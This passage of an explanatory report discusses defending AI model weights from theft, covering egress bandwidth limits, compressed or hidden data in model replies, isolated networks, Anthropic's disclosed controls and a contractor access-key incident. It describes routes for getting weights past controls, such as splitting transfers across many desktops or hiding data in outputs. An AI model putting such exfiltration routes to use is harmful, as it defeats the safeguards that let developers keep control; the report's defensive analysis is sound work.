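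The bandwidth limit has to be at the weight store. A limit at the gateway would be nearly useless, because 500 remote desktops might need a megabit per second each, and an attacker could use that combined capacity to copy out a terabyte in under four and a half hours.

To get more work through a narrow connection, Thiergart and colleagues propose moving data-hungry systems inside the boundary, sending out summaries instead of raw results, and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. They acknowledge that restricting the connection depends on the weights being much larger than the output the lab needs. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text generally compresses better than weights, so a lab can set a tighter limit than the raw size of its output suggests. It also sketches a design in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker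 one, which then writes the full reply.

Limiting outgoing data is harder when a model serves the public. If a million customers each receive 5,000 words a day, about 30 gigabytes of text leave daily. A limit that allows this much would let a terabyte of weights out in 33 days, and a compressed copy much sooner. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore combines limits with checks for data hidden in the replies. It also recommends allowing outgoing messages only in response to incoming requests.

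A limit on network transfers doesn't stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building, and legitimate transfers too big for the connection have to travel on encrypted drives. The limit also doesn't protect ideas, since a description of a training method may fit in a few kilobytes. The device that enforces the limit becomes critical, because if an administrator can raise the limit remotely, an intruder with that administrator's password can too.

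### What AI companies disclose about their own designs

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around its model weights. They were among more than 100 security controls adopted with the release of Claude Opus 4, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. Anthropic's systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests a theft. The company expected to eventually set the limits low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise "significantly compromised" its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected, but it didn't say what the limits were. It also said that these protections were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

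In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19, it had built prototype environments with no outside connection, though without matching physical security, and run workloads in them to learn how much they would reduce productivity. The company said it planned to put the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun to introduce the necessary controls.

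Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether the output of its production systems comes from a particular set of weights. This could make it harder to hide stolen data in replies. To build the prototype, the company began signing all model text that passes between its internal systems, and the signing has already caught one harmless error.

An incident this spring shows the difference between using a model and having its weights. A few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took weights or reached the company's core networks, so the controls around the weights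 either worked or were never tested. The weeks of unnoticed access are a reason not to assume the ten-day detection time used above.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues offers only indirect evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its contributors include a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind and the executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the draft states that contributing doesn't necessarily mean endorsing everything in it. Their involvement suggests that people with experience running these companies' security take the measures seriously, but it isn't evidence that any of the three companies has adopted them.

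Such disclosures may never reveal which gateways a company uses. Anthropic removes some details from the public version of its roadmap to avoid informing attackers about its current protections, and attackers who knew which gateway a company used would know where to look for a zero-day. A limit on outbound data is less sensitive because it should hold even if attackers know it. A company could state what share of its weights can leave in a year, so that outsiders could judge the protection without learning anything about the gateway.
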